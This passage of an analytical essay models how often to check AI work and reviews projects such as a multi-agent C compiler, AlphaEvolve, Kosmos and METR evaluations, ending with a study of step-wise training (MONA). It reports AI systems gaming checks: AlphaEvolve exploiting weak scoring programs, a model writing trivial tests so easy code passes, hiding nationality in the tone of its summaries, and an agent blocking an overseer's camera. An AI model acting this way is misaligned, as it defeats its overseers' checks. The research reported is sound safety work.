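| Spacing | Cost per useful hour, 1-hour check | Cost per useful hour, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5.06 | 2.03 |
| 1 hour | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 4 hours | 1.53 | 2.44 |
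| 12 hours | 1.97 | 3.64 |
| 20 hours | 2.85 | 5.44 |

When r is 1, the best policy is to check every small piece of work as soon as it is finished, and the project still takes twice as many hours as the work alone. More reliable workers would not help much. Even if they never made an error, the proportional check would keep the total at 2 hours per useful hour for as long as it was required, whereas the 1-hour check would hardly ever be needed and the total would approach 1 hour.

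Benoit, Herault and colleagues (2025) reach the same limit for computers in *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors*. In their replication scheme, the machine runs each segment until two runs agree. It needs two correct runs, which takes 2e^(LW) runs on average, so replication always requires at least twice the computation of running the segment once.

Lean code is at the other extreme. By the earlier estimates, compiling the Fermat proof cost about a ten-thousandth as much as producing it, so even a strictly proportional check would add almost nothing to the total cost. For single experiments in cancer biology, r is probably above 1, so checking every result by replication would more than double the cost of a project. An r of 2.9, the higher of the earlier estimates, would nearly quadruple it.

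Many checks have both a fixed and a proportional part. Repeating a mouse experiment takes some preparation however many mice it uses, plus work for each mouse. If a check takes F hours plus r hours for each hour of work it covers, the workers spend (1 + r + F/W)e^(LW) hours per useful hour. The best spacing is the same as for a fixed check that takes F/(1 + r) hours, but the total is 1 + r times as high. With F = 1 hour and r = 1, the workers should check every 2.9 hours, and will spend 2.7 hours per useful hour.

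### What imperfect checks let through

Most checks miss some errors. Suppose each segment has a probability p of containing an error, and the check has recall s and never raises a false alarm. A segment passes if it is correct, which has probability 1 − p, or if it is wrong and the check misses the error, which has probability p(1 − s). The probability that a passed segment is wrong is therefore

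p(1 − s)/(1 − ps).

For a chain of 50 segments with p = 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Recall | Passed segments that are wrong | Chance that the whole chain is right | Attempts per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no check) | 10% | 0.5% | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 7.2% | 2.4% | 1.03 |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 58% | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 95% | 1.11 |

A check that catches 30% of errors, about the share of planted errors that the medical journal's reviewers caught, makes almost no difference to a chain of this length. Catching 90% makes a large difference, but in a chain of 500 segments it would still leave only a 0.4% chance that everything is right. Repeating a weak check may not help much, since further runs of the same model caught nothing new in Litvak's test.

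False alarms add repeated work and also make the chain less likely to be right. Suppose the check with a recall of 0.9 also rejects 20% of correct segments. The average number of attempts per segment rises from 1.10 to 1.37, and the chance that the whole chain is right falls from 58% to 50%. This chance falls because the check rejects more good segments but still passes the same share of bad ones, so bad segments make up more of what passes.

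An error may also become visible only after several more steps. A wrong unit in a table might go unnoticed until a later calculation gives an absurd result, and by then the latest checkpoint may contain the error. Benoit and colleagues therefore keep several checkpoints. If every error becomes detectable within a known number of steps, a passed check shows that work from before that period is sound, but more recent work may still contain errors. When a check fails, the computer returns to the most recent checkpoint known to be sound. In their simulations, this typically took half as long as replication when errors were rare. Replication did better only when errors were very frequent and could stay hidden for up to 100 steps. For AI workers, nobody can guarantee such a limit, because a wrong assumption may never produce an absurd result.

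### Choosing among partial checks

Teams can combine a slow check that catches every error with faster ones that catch only some. *Which Verification for Soft Error Detection?* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, 2015) studies a scheme with a full check before every checkpoint and partial checks in between. The partial checks save time by finding some errors before the workers reach the full check.

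To choose among them, Bautista-Gomez and colleagues compare accuracy with cost. If saving the work is free, a partial check with recall s that costs v scores

[s/(2 − s)] ÷ [v/V],

where V is the cost of the full check. The check with the highest score is normally the best choice, and it is worth using only if the score is above 2. The term s/(2 − s) grows faster than recall, so a good check can be the better buy even if it catches fewer errors per dollar.

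Suppose a full check costs $100, and a team can choose between two AI reviewers.

| Reviewer | Recall | Cost | Recall per dollar | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper | 0.3 | $5 | 0.060 | 3.5 |
| Better | 0.9 | $20 | 0.045 | 4.1 |

The better reviewer is preferable, but the gain is small. By the same theory, one such review halfway between full checks reduces the overhead by about 4%. Even free partial checks that caught every error immediately would reduce it by at most 29%, because in this scheme the workers still return to the last full checkpoint.

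The choice of reviewer matters far more when there is no full check. In the 50-segment chain, the cheaper reviewer would save about $840 over the whole project but lower the chance of a correct result from 58% to 2.4%.

Benoit and colleagues cite a proof that such schemes should never use partial checks that raise any false alarms. That result comes from computing, where true errors are rare and a false alarm wastes a lot of good work. It may not hold for AI workers who get a tenth of their segments wrong, especially if someone can look into an alarm before discarding any work.

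### Working while a check is pending

Suppose a reviewer charges very little but takes 24 hours to return a verdict. If the workers stop and wait, the full 24 hours count as checking time. The best spacing between checkpoints is then about 13 hours, and each useful hour of work takes 5.5 hours of calendar time.

The workers could instead carry on and send off a new segment for checking every 4 hours. About 18% of these segments contain an error. When one does, the workers lose that segment and the next 24 hours of work, which they built on it. On average, a correct 4-hour segment takes

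4 + (e^(0.2) − 1) × 28 = 10.2 hours,

or about 2.5 hours per useful hour.

| Policy | Calendar hours per useful hour | Hours of work per useful hour |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for each verdict, check every 13 hours | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| Work ahead, check every 4 hours | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Working ahead more than halves the calendar time, but it takes about a third more work and about four times as many checks. It is a good choice if computing is cheap and the reviewer can handle several segments at once.

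Working ahead wastes much more work when the check takes far longer than the usual time between errors. If the check takes eleven days, as with the mouse tumours, working ahead in 4-hour segments takes about 16 hours of work per useful hour. This would take less than half as much calendar time as waiting for each result, but most of the work done ahead would be thrown away. The workers could instead spend the wait on something that doesn't depend on the pending result, such as preparing a different experiment.

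Keeping extra copies of the work can also reduce the loss. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) considers schemes with several saved copies per check, which suit slow checks. After a failed check, the workers can check the copy from the middle of the segment. About half the time, that copy is sound and they have to redo only the second half. The extra check therefore saves about a quarter of a segment on average, and is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. A 3-minute check on one-hour segments is easily worthwhile. A 1-hour check on 4-hour segments only breaks even, and a 20-hour check takes longer than the whole segment.

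### Checking the results that matter most

Equal spacing makes sense if every hour of work is equally risky and important. In a real project, much more of the later work depends on some results than on others. Suppose a result has probability p of being wrong, and D hours of later work would have to be redone if it were. A perfect check saves p × D hours on average, so it is worth running if p × D is greater than V.

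If a dataset has a 5% chance of containing a serious error and 200 hours of analysis will depend on it, a 1-hour check saves 10 hours on average. If only a chart that takes an hour to redraw depends on it, the same check saves 3 minutes on average. A replication that takes 20 hours would be worthwhile only if more than 400 hours of work depended on the dataset. IFP uses the same reasoning to argue for replicating heavily cited papers.

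This calculation assumes that somebody will eventually discover the error. If nobody does, the loss is the harm the wrong result causes, which can be much greater than the effort of redoing the work. A chart that no later step depends on may still be worth checking if a doctor will use it to choose a dose.

Tracking dependencies between tasks also reduces the work that must be repeated after a failure. If 6 of 40 tasks used a faulty dataset, only those 6 need repeating. *Dependency-Aware Rollback and Checkpoint-Restart for Distributed Task-Based Runtimes* (2017) applies this idea to computing jobs made up of many small tasks. It also notes that Young's and Daly's formulas assume a failure sends the whole job back to the last checkpoint, and leaves open whether they are accurate when only part of the job goes back.

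A system can also decide when to check by monitoring the work. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) compares two policies for AI agents that operate a computer. One had a large model check the work every 3, 5 or 7 steps, and the other did so when it detected certain events in the agent's work. Even the best fixed interval cost substantially more per task than the event-based policy. It was also notably less accurate on a set of web tasks averaging about ten steps, perhaps because fixed checks often come at unhelpful moments in such short tasks.

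When people do the checking, finding the error takes time too. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise AI agents on tasks such as booking travel. After noticing a wrong result, most went back to the beginning and looked through the steps one by one. The researchers built a model for placing checks that includes the time needed for this search, for confirming a result and for redoing the work. It can space checks unevenly when some steps are more likely to fail. In a test with 48 people, checking at the model's checkpoints took 13.5% less time than checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. The test used simulated agents with fixed errors, so the time saved may differ with real ones.

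### Checking only at the end

Checking once, at the end, is best for short projects. If there is one error per 20 hours of work and a check takes 1 hour, adding a second check in the middle saves time only when the project takes more than about 5.6 hours. If a check takes 20 hours, that threshold rises to about 17 hours.

For long projects, a single final check is very wasteful if a failure means starting again. If a final check examines every segment of the 50-segment chain with a recall of 0.9, a chain that passes has the same 58% chance of being right as one with a check after every segment. But only 0.9% of chains would pass, so the workers would need about 112 attempts at the whole chain, or 5,600 segments of work, compared with 55 segments if they checked after each one.

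The difference is much smaller if the final check shows where the error is and the workers can repair it without starting again. A misspelt name in a report is just as easy to fix at the end, but an error in the data that an entire analysis depends on is harder to fix by then.

Sometimes nobody can check the work until it is finished. Half of a new compression algorithm, for example, may not run at all, and no test exists for whether its design is promising. The workers can then look for intermediate results that have their own specifications, or divide the project so that it produces some. Otherwise they have to make many attempts or accept the risk of an unchecked result.

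### Where AI workers break the assumptions

The model assumes a constant error rate. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply from one point in the chain to another, even though every step was the same kind of calculation. Research and programming tasks vary much more, so their error rates probably do too.

A rough estimate of the average error rate is good enough for spacing the checks, because the total time needed changes slowly near the best spacing. Suppose a manager with a 1-hour check thinks errors come every 80 hours, but they come every 20. The manager would check every 8.5 hours instead of every 4, and the time needed per useful hour of work would rise from 1.53 hours to 1.71. Overestimating the error rate by a factor of four would raise it to 1.70. Zhao and colleagues also prove that if the error rate varies between two known limits, the expected time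 stays between the times at those limits. A manager who knows which steps are hard can do better by checking those more closely.

The assumption that retries are independent is a bigger problem. Rerunning a program after a cosmic ray flips a bit almost always works, but an AI worker that misunderstood a task may misunderstand it again. With the 1-hour check, 18% of segments fail at the first attempt. If each retry then fails half the time, the cost per useful hour rises from 1.53 to 1.70. If the worker can't do 2% of segments at all, a project of 25 segments has about a 40% chance of getting stuck, however often the worker retries. Young noticed something similar in 1974, writing that failures tend to cluster "because you think you have the cause of the failure fixed ..."

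Retries can also succeed more often than assumed in the model. A failed test often produces a message that explains what went wrong, and a worker that reads it has an advantage over one that starts afresh. After a few failures, it makes sense to bring in a different AI model or a person.

For checks that repeat the work, Benoit and colleagues assume that two faulty runs never give the same wrong answer. This is reasonable for random hardware faults, but two runs of the same AI model can easily share a mistake. If both treat 1900 as a leap year, their answers will agree and the check will pass. Repeating the work then takes as much work as before but catches a smaller share of errors. Using a different model for the second run should help to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

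Finally, the model assumes that an error stays within its segment until the check catches it. If an error has passed an earlier check, every retry from the latest checkpoint starts from the same bad data. Such errors can be hard to trace. In 5 of the 40 trials run by Zhou and colleagues, participants failed to identify an existing error. In three of those, they knew something had gone wrong but couldn't find the first mistake, partly because they had expected the agent to correct itself later.

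Workers can also spread an error beyond the files that a checkpoint restores. If one writes a wrong conclusion into shared notes, for example, those notes have to go back to the earlier version too. Restoring a checkpoint can't unsend an email or revive a dead cell line, so the check has to come before any step that can't be undone, even if the usual spacing would put it hours later.

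## What has happened when AI systems did long projects with cheap checks and with costly ones?

### A C compiler written by 16 agents

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run. Programmers have tested compilers for decades, typically by compiling a small program, running it and comparing the output with the known answer. Nicholas Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 used such tests to write a compiler for the language C in two weeks. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code, can build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

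The agents chose their own tasks. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small file, so that the others would pick something else, and merged its changes into the shared code when it finished. Each session started with no memory of earlier ones, so the agents kept notes for later sessions. They read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, a ratio of about 14 to 1.

Carlini spent most of the human effort on the tests and the way they reported results, because an agent working alone will solve the wrong problem if the tests are faulty. Agents also tended to spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent had its own sample and kept it from run to run, so it could notice when it had broken something. Sixteen independent 10% samples together cover about 81% of the tests, while sixteen 1% samples cover only 15%. Near the end, new features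 often broke old ones, and Carlini set up stricter automatic testing of every change.

The test suites contained hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could work on a different failure. The Linux kernel was one giant test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 of them didn't help. Carlini got around this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in that selection, and if it failed, the agent could narrow the selection. If one file in 2,048 is faulty, halving the number of possible files each time finds it in 11 builds. Some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those took a further search.

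The compiler still can't replace GCC. It fails on some projects, and its output runs more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisation turned off. Its assembler and linker, which do the last steps of the translation, were still buggy. Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start up on ordinary PC processors, and the agents never produced one that was short enough, so their compiler calls GCC for that part. Someone who tested only whether Linux starts would not notice the call to GCC. Willison quotes the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who reviewed the code and called it a "competent textbook implementation".

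The $20,000 doesn't include Carlini's own time. If he spent 80 hours designing the tests, at $100 an hour, his time would add $8,000, or 40% of what the agents cost. GCC and the test suites were free, but other programmers had put decades of work into them. A team building something new has no finished version to compare it with.

### AlphaEvolve and other automatic scores

AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, needs a problem written as code and a program that scores solutions. According to the company's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), AI models write many candidates, the scoring program ranks them, and the best become the starting point for the next round. This can continue for a long time without human attention because the program scores every step.

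Some of the scores are close to perfect checks. Alexander Novikov and colleagues (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. A computer can confirm that the new method works for every possible pair of tables by expanding the algebra. For programs that assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, the score came from a simulator loaded with past workloads, which is a weaker check. Google put the winning program into service, and it recovers about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average.

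When Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, it sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring program. For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the program tests only a thousand points, the search may find a function that dips below zero between them. The mathematicians had to notice such cases and write stricter checks. In fields such as materials science, Google DeepMind treats even the highest-scoring candidates as leads, because someone still has to make and measure the material.

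An automatic score also makes it easier to compare AI systems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for further training an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, making them 1.8 times as fast. Anyone can time a script, so the comparison didn't depend on experts' opinions of the code.

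Mathematics has an even better check when the proof is in Lean, as with Claude's 11-day proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Google DeepMind's Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, so people still have to review them. One part of the system writes a proof, and another looks for flaws and sends it back for revision. In February 2026 it solved six of the ten unpublished research problems in the First Proof contest within a week, the best result of any entrant. Thang Luong, who led the work, expects AI to produce such proofs faster than mathematicians can read them.

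### Kosmos, checked one statement at a time

Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal and looks for discoveries. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that it works for up to 12 hours per run, executing an average of 42,000 lines of code and reading an average of 1,500 papers. It then writes three or four reports in which every statement cites either the code or a paper.

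No program can score such a report, so Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports. The scientists did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They did their own analysis or searched the literature, then marked each statement as supported or refuted. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Basis of the statement | Checked | Supported | Share |
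|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |

With only 19 synthesis statements, the true rate for that type could be anywhere from about 34% to 80%, but it is probably lower than the rates for the other types. If a synthesis needs one correct analysis and one correct reading of the literature, both will be right only about 70% of the time (0.855 × 0.821), and the conclusion drawn from them can still be wrong.

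Mitchener and colleagues assume that a scientist needs two hours for an analysis and 15 minutes to read a paper. At those rates, and if each synthesis takes two and a quarter hours, checking the 102 statements takes about 160 hours, or $16,000 at $100 an hour. The statements come from three reports, roughly what one run produces, and Edison charged $200 a run at launch, so r is about 80. Doing the work of an average run by hand would take a scientist about 707 hours and cost $70,700, which would make r about 0.23. Buying a run and checking everything in it therefore costs less than a quarter as much as doing the work by hand, even though r is far higher for the run. A user who skips the check saves another $16,000 but doesn't know which fifth of the statements are wrong.

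In one run, researchers who had found that cooling protects the brains of mice from injury gave Kosmos their unpublished measurements of the chemicals in those brains. Kosmos's estimates for the most affected chemicals matched theirs almost exactly, and it reached the same explanation, that the cooled cells recycle the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It then tried to rule out the possibility that the cells were making new ones. But the data included only the amount of each chemical, and distinguishing recycling from new production requires measuring how quickly the amounts change. Checking the analysis by rerunning it would give the same result, so settling the question takes another experiment.

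### Hypotheses that went to a laboratory

Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist proposes and ranks hypotheses. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance, and had not yet published the answer. Within two days Co-Scientist returned five explanations. Its top-ranked explanation was the team's own, that the bacteria's mobile DNA picks up tails from viruses and uses them to enter new species. Penadés has said that the pieces of the answer had already appeared in separate publications. The team could confirm the explanation quickly only because they had already done the experiments. A laboratory without those results would have had to test the explanations itself, which would probably have taken years.

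Gary Peltz at Stanford used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. It picked three and Peltz picked two. When Peltz's laboratory tested all five on live human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's worked and neither of Peltz's did. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the system chooses better than an expert, because if two of the five drugs work, random picking would put both among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time.

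Ali Ghareeb and colleagues (2025) used Robin, an earlier system from the non-profit FutureHouse, to look for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Over more than one round, Robin proposed drugs, people tested them on retinal cells, and Robin analysed the results. This led to ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. The project took about two and a half months from the first idea to a submitted paper. Clinical trials would still have to test whether ripasudil helps patients with the disease.

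### Laboratories run by robots

At the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, robots mix and heat powders to make new inorganic materials, and software identifies each product from the way it scatters X-rays. In 2023 Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Josh Leeman and colleagues (2024) went through the X-ray data by hand and concluded that the lab had not made any new materials. In many cases, the predicted crystal had two metals in an orderly pattern, but the product was probably a known compound with the same metals mixed at random. The two can be hard to tell apart by X-rays. The robots worked quickly, but the automatic check was too weak to support the claim that the materials were new.

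Automated laboratories do better when an instrument can measure success directly. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for making a protein without living cells. Ginkgo's robots ran the reactions and measured the yield, and the cost of making the protein fell by 40%. The protein glows, so its yield was easy to measure. Other proteins may not glow, and the best mixtures for them may be different.

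In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026), James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, says that lab automation is so far mostly limited to some chemistry experiments. Work with animals is much harder to automate, he says, and existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Google DeepMind, which is investing in an automated laboratory, says that robots can't make cells grow faster.

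### What 637 scientists reported

In September 2026, Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that most of this time went back into research (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026, *AI in Science*). About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports that for about 44%, the main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection.

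Among the scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes. These figures are the scientists' own estimates, and the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, a check or a revision, and did so more often when the request called for more expertise. The messages don't include checks made elsewhere, such as running an experiment, so a third is probably an underestimate of how often the scientists check.

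A growing backlog doesn't have to be a problem. A laboratory that used to choose among 20 hypotheses and now chooses among 200 can test as many as before and learn more from them, if its ranking is any good. But Codreanu and colleagues also found a shift towards safer questions, so some scientists may be using the wider choice to avoid risk.

### METR's judgement tasks and OpenAI's own research

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that an AI system completes half the time. It was doubling about every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) extended the set of tasks. METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom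 America, 2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review.

AI models continued to improve exponentially on tasks where a program can check the answer. They did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design tasks, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Presumably a design can meet that standard without being useful enough for METR to adopt.

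METR's staff had to read and judge each design, so evidence of this kind accumulates slowly. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decide which ideas and results to pursue. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed two months later with success rates for tasks that OpenAI's researchers had delegated to agents. Agents finished 46% of the tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The rate depended heavily on the type of task. Udinmwen (2026),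 in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on a training run, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

Some of OpenAI's researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. If one of them spent a whole eight-hour day checking the output, at $100 an hour, the checking would cost $800 and r would be only 0.035 in money. But the researcher would have no time for anything else, so at that point their attention limits how much of the output they can check.

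In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found on its own tasks and 41 times as long as those Google found on its own. Real work is evidently harder for AI than benchmark tasks that take people the same time. It is unclear how much of this difference comes from the effort of checking, because researchers' requests also leave more unsaid than benchmark tasks do and depend more on a company's existing code.

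### Does checking hold back progress?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. The best conferences reject most human papers too, but the agents' papers were apparently not close to being accepted.

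The evidence for a wide gap between tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are hard to check is stronger than the evidence that the gap is growing. Tracking its growth would require measuring both kinds of task on the same scale, and a judgment such as "borderline above the bar" can't be converted into hours. Even the time horizon is an uneven scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. A system's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

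In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini and co-authors argue that as AI makes work cheap to carry out, growth comes to depend on how much of that work people can verify and take responsibility for. Companies are then tempted to use unchecked work, because they benefit immediately, while the errors appear later and often harm someone else.

For science, Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes a fraction f of a project s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project becomes

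1/(1 − f + f/s)

times as fast. If reading and thinking up hypotheses take 5% of the time, making them 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%. In the cancer biology project, laboratory work took 90 of the average 197 weeks. If AI had reduced everything else to nothing, including peer review, the replications would have been finished 2.2 times as fast.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of laboratory work, but AI can change how much is needed. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where experiments limit the speed of research, AI can compare hypotheses with earlier results and choose a more informative experiment to do next. If a laboratory tests 20 drugs a year and 5% of them work, it finds one a year. If AI picks better candidates and 15% work, it finds three without testing any faster. Peltz's result would be an example if it held up in a larger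 sample.

Catalini's argument depends on the cost of checking, which is falling quickly for some kinds of work, such as finding the errors in CRED's test papers. People's capacity to verify will matter less where AI can do most of the checking. But the verifiers tested on CRED only read papers, while scientists report a backlog of hypotheses that have to be tested in a laboratory, where costs have fallen much less. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to ask how drug testing could become faster, for example by doing more of it in simulation.

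Skills that AI systems learn on checkable tasks may also carry over to tasks that are harder to check. AI systems improved on METR's design tasks within a year, which suggests some carryover because it is hard to train them on such work with automatic scoring. But the improvement could also come from training on examples of good research, so it doesn't show how far skills transfer.

### Separating the check from everything else

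The projects with cheap checks also differed from those with costly ones in other ways. The agents that wrote the C compiler had no internet access, but Claude had almost certainly learned from textbooks and open-source compilers in training. Kosmos and Co-Scientist worked on questions that are hard for human experts too, and they ran on older models than the one that wrote the compiler.

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for simple properties of tasks that explain where AI agents do unusually well. It found little or no support for any of the explanations it tested, which the author attributes mostly to the limits of the data and the method. METR has suggested that agents do better on a set of programming tasks called MirrorCode than on its older tasks because MirrorCode has a precise specification that a program can check, and because AI companies may already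 train on similar tasks. These two reasons are hard to separate, because companies can train most easily on tasks that are easy to check.

Ease of checking alone doesn't explain OpenAI's figures well. Inference code is usually easy to test, since it should produce the right output and run fast, but agents failed at most of the complex inference coding tasks.

The compiler project comes closest to a fair comparison, because the check changed while the model and the task stayed the same. Before Carlini brought in GCC, the agents were stuck on the Linux kernel. Afterwards they could find out which files were at fault, and they eventually compiled all of them. But a good check was not enough for the 16-bit startup code. Linux limits that code to 32 kilobytes, and a computer can check the size instantly, but the agents' best version was over 60 kilobytes.

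## What does costly checking mean for AI that is trained and judged one step at a time?

Developers use checks both to train AI systems and to judge finished work. When reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) covers a series of steps, an early step can earn a reward by making a later check easier to pass. For example, an agent that writes its own tests can write easy ones.

Some AI safety researchers propose rewarding each step separately. An overseer, either a person or another AI system, scores each step when the agent takes it. Later events don't change the score, so the agent gains nothing from setting up later steps. But the overseer has to judge each step before anyone knows how it turned out, which is much harder in research than in programming.

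### From supervising the process to MONA

In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought argued in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* that people should judge an AI system by how it does a task, because the final result is often unavailable or easy to game. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. An AI business adviser could likewise learn to make decisions that a well-informed supervisor finds sensible in advance, rather than decisions that turned out to raise profits.

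Training and judging AI one step at a time requires dividing a long task into short ones that make sense on their own. Stuhlmüller and Byun also concede that training on the final result can almost always improve any single measure of success, so developers will be tempted to train that way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose step i so as to maximise

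r_i + r_(i+1) + … + r_T,

the sum of all rewards from that step to the last. MONA trains it to maximise only

r_i + a_i,

where r_i is the immediate reward and a_i is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later on. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

### An agent that writes its own tests

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on short Python problems. The model first wrote ten tests for each problem, each pairing an input with its expected output. Another language model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The first model then wrote a program, which was scored by the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for long code. Because the model was already good at such problems,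 the prompt told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

Suppose the model can write either thorough tests or easy ones, and all of them are correct.

| Tests | Score for the tests | Score for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests because their total reward is higher. Under MONA, the test-writing step receives 0.9 for either kind of test, so training doesn't favour the easy ones, even though the overseer can't tell them apart.

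The results followed this pattern in ten training runs with each method. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, so a trivial program could pass them. Its measured score was higher than with MONA, but its programs did worse on good tests that the researchers had kept back. Both methods used the same scores and differed only in whether the program's score also counted towards the test-writing step.

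MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. The model could still write a program that recognises its ten test inputs and returns stored answers. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such cheating is usually easier to detect, and they advise making each step the largest unit the overseer can judge accurately.

### When the overseer is imperfect

Another experiment shows why approval must not depend on results. A model summarized loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary whether to lend. By design, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA prevented this, but when the researchers based approval on the decision that a frozen model made from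 the summary, the hidden signal reappeared.

A third experiment used a grid world called Camera Dropbox, in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can score twice by first blocking the camera that watches the hole. When the researchers added random noise to the overseer's scores, the agent had to plan over more steps to do the task well, and this longer planning also made it more likely to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, some planning lengths gave good results without cheating, but a poor overseer leaves a narrower range of them.

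In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples to predict intended and cheating behaviour. The first two rows of the table come from results released by the original team.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
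| MONA, best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The agent with the learned overseer never cheated, but it mostly failed to do anything useful. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may have failed because it had too little training. Its 0% cheating rate is therefore weak evidence that the learned overseer would prevent cheating in an agent capable of it.

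### Scoring a step in programming and in research

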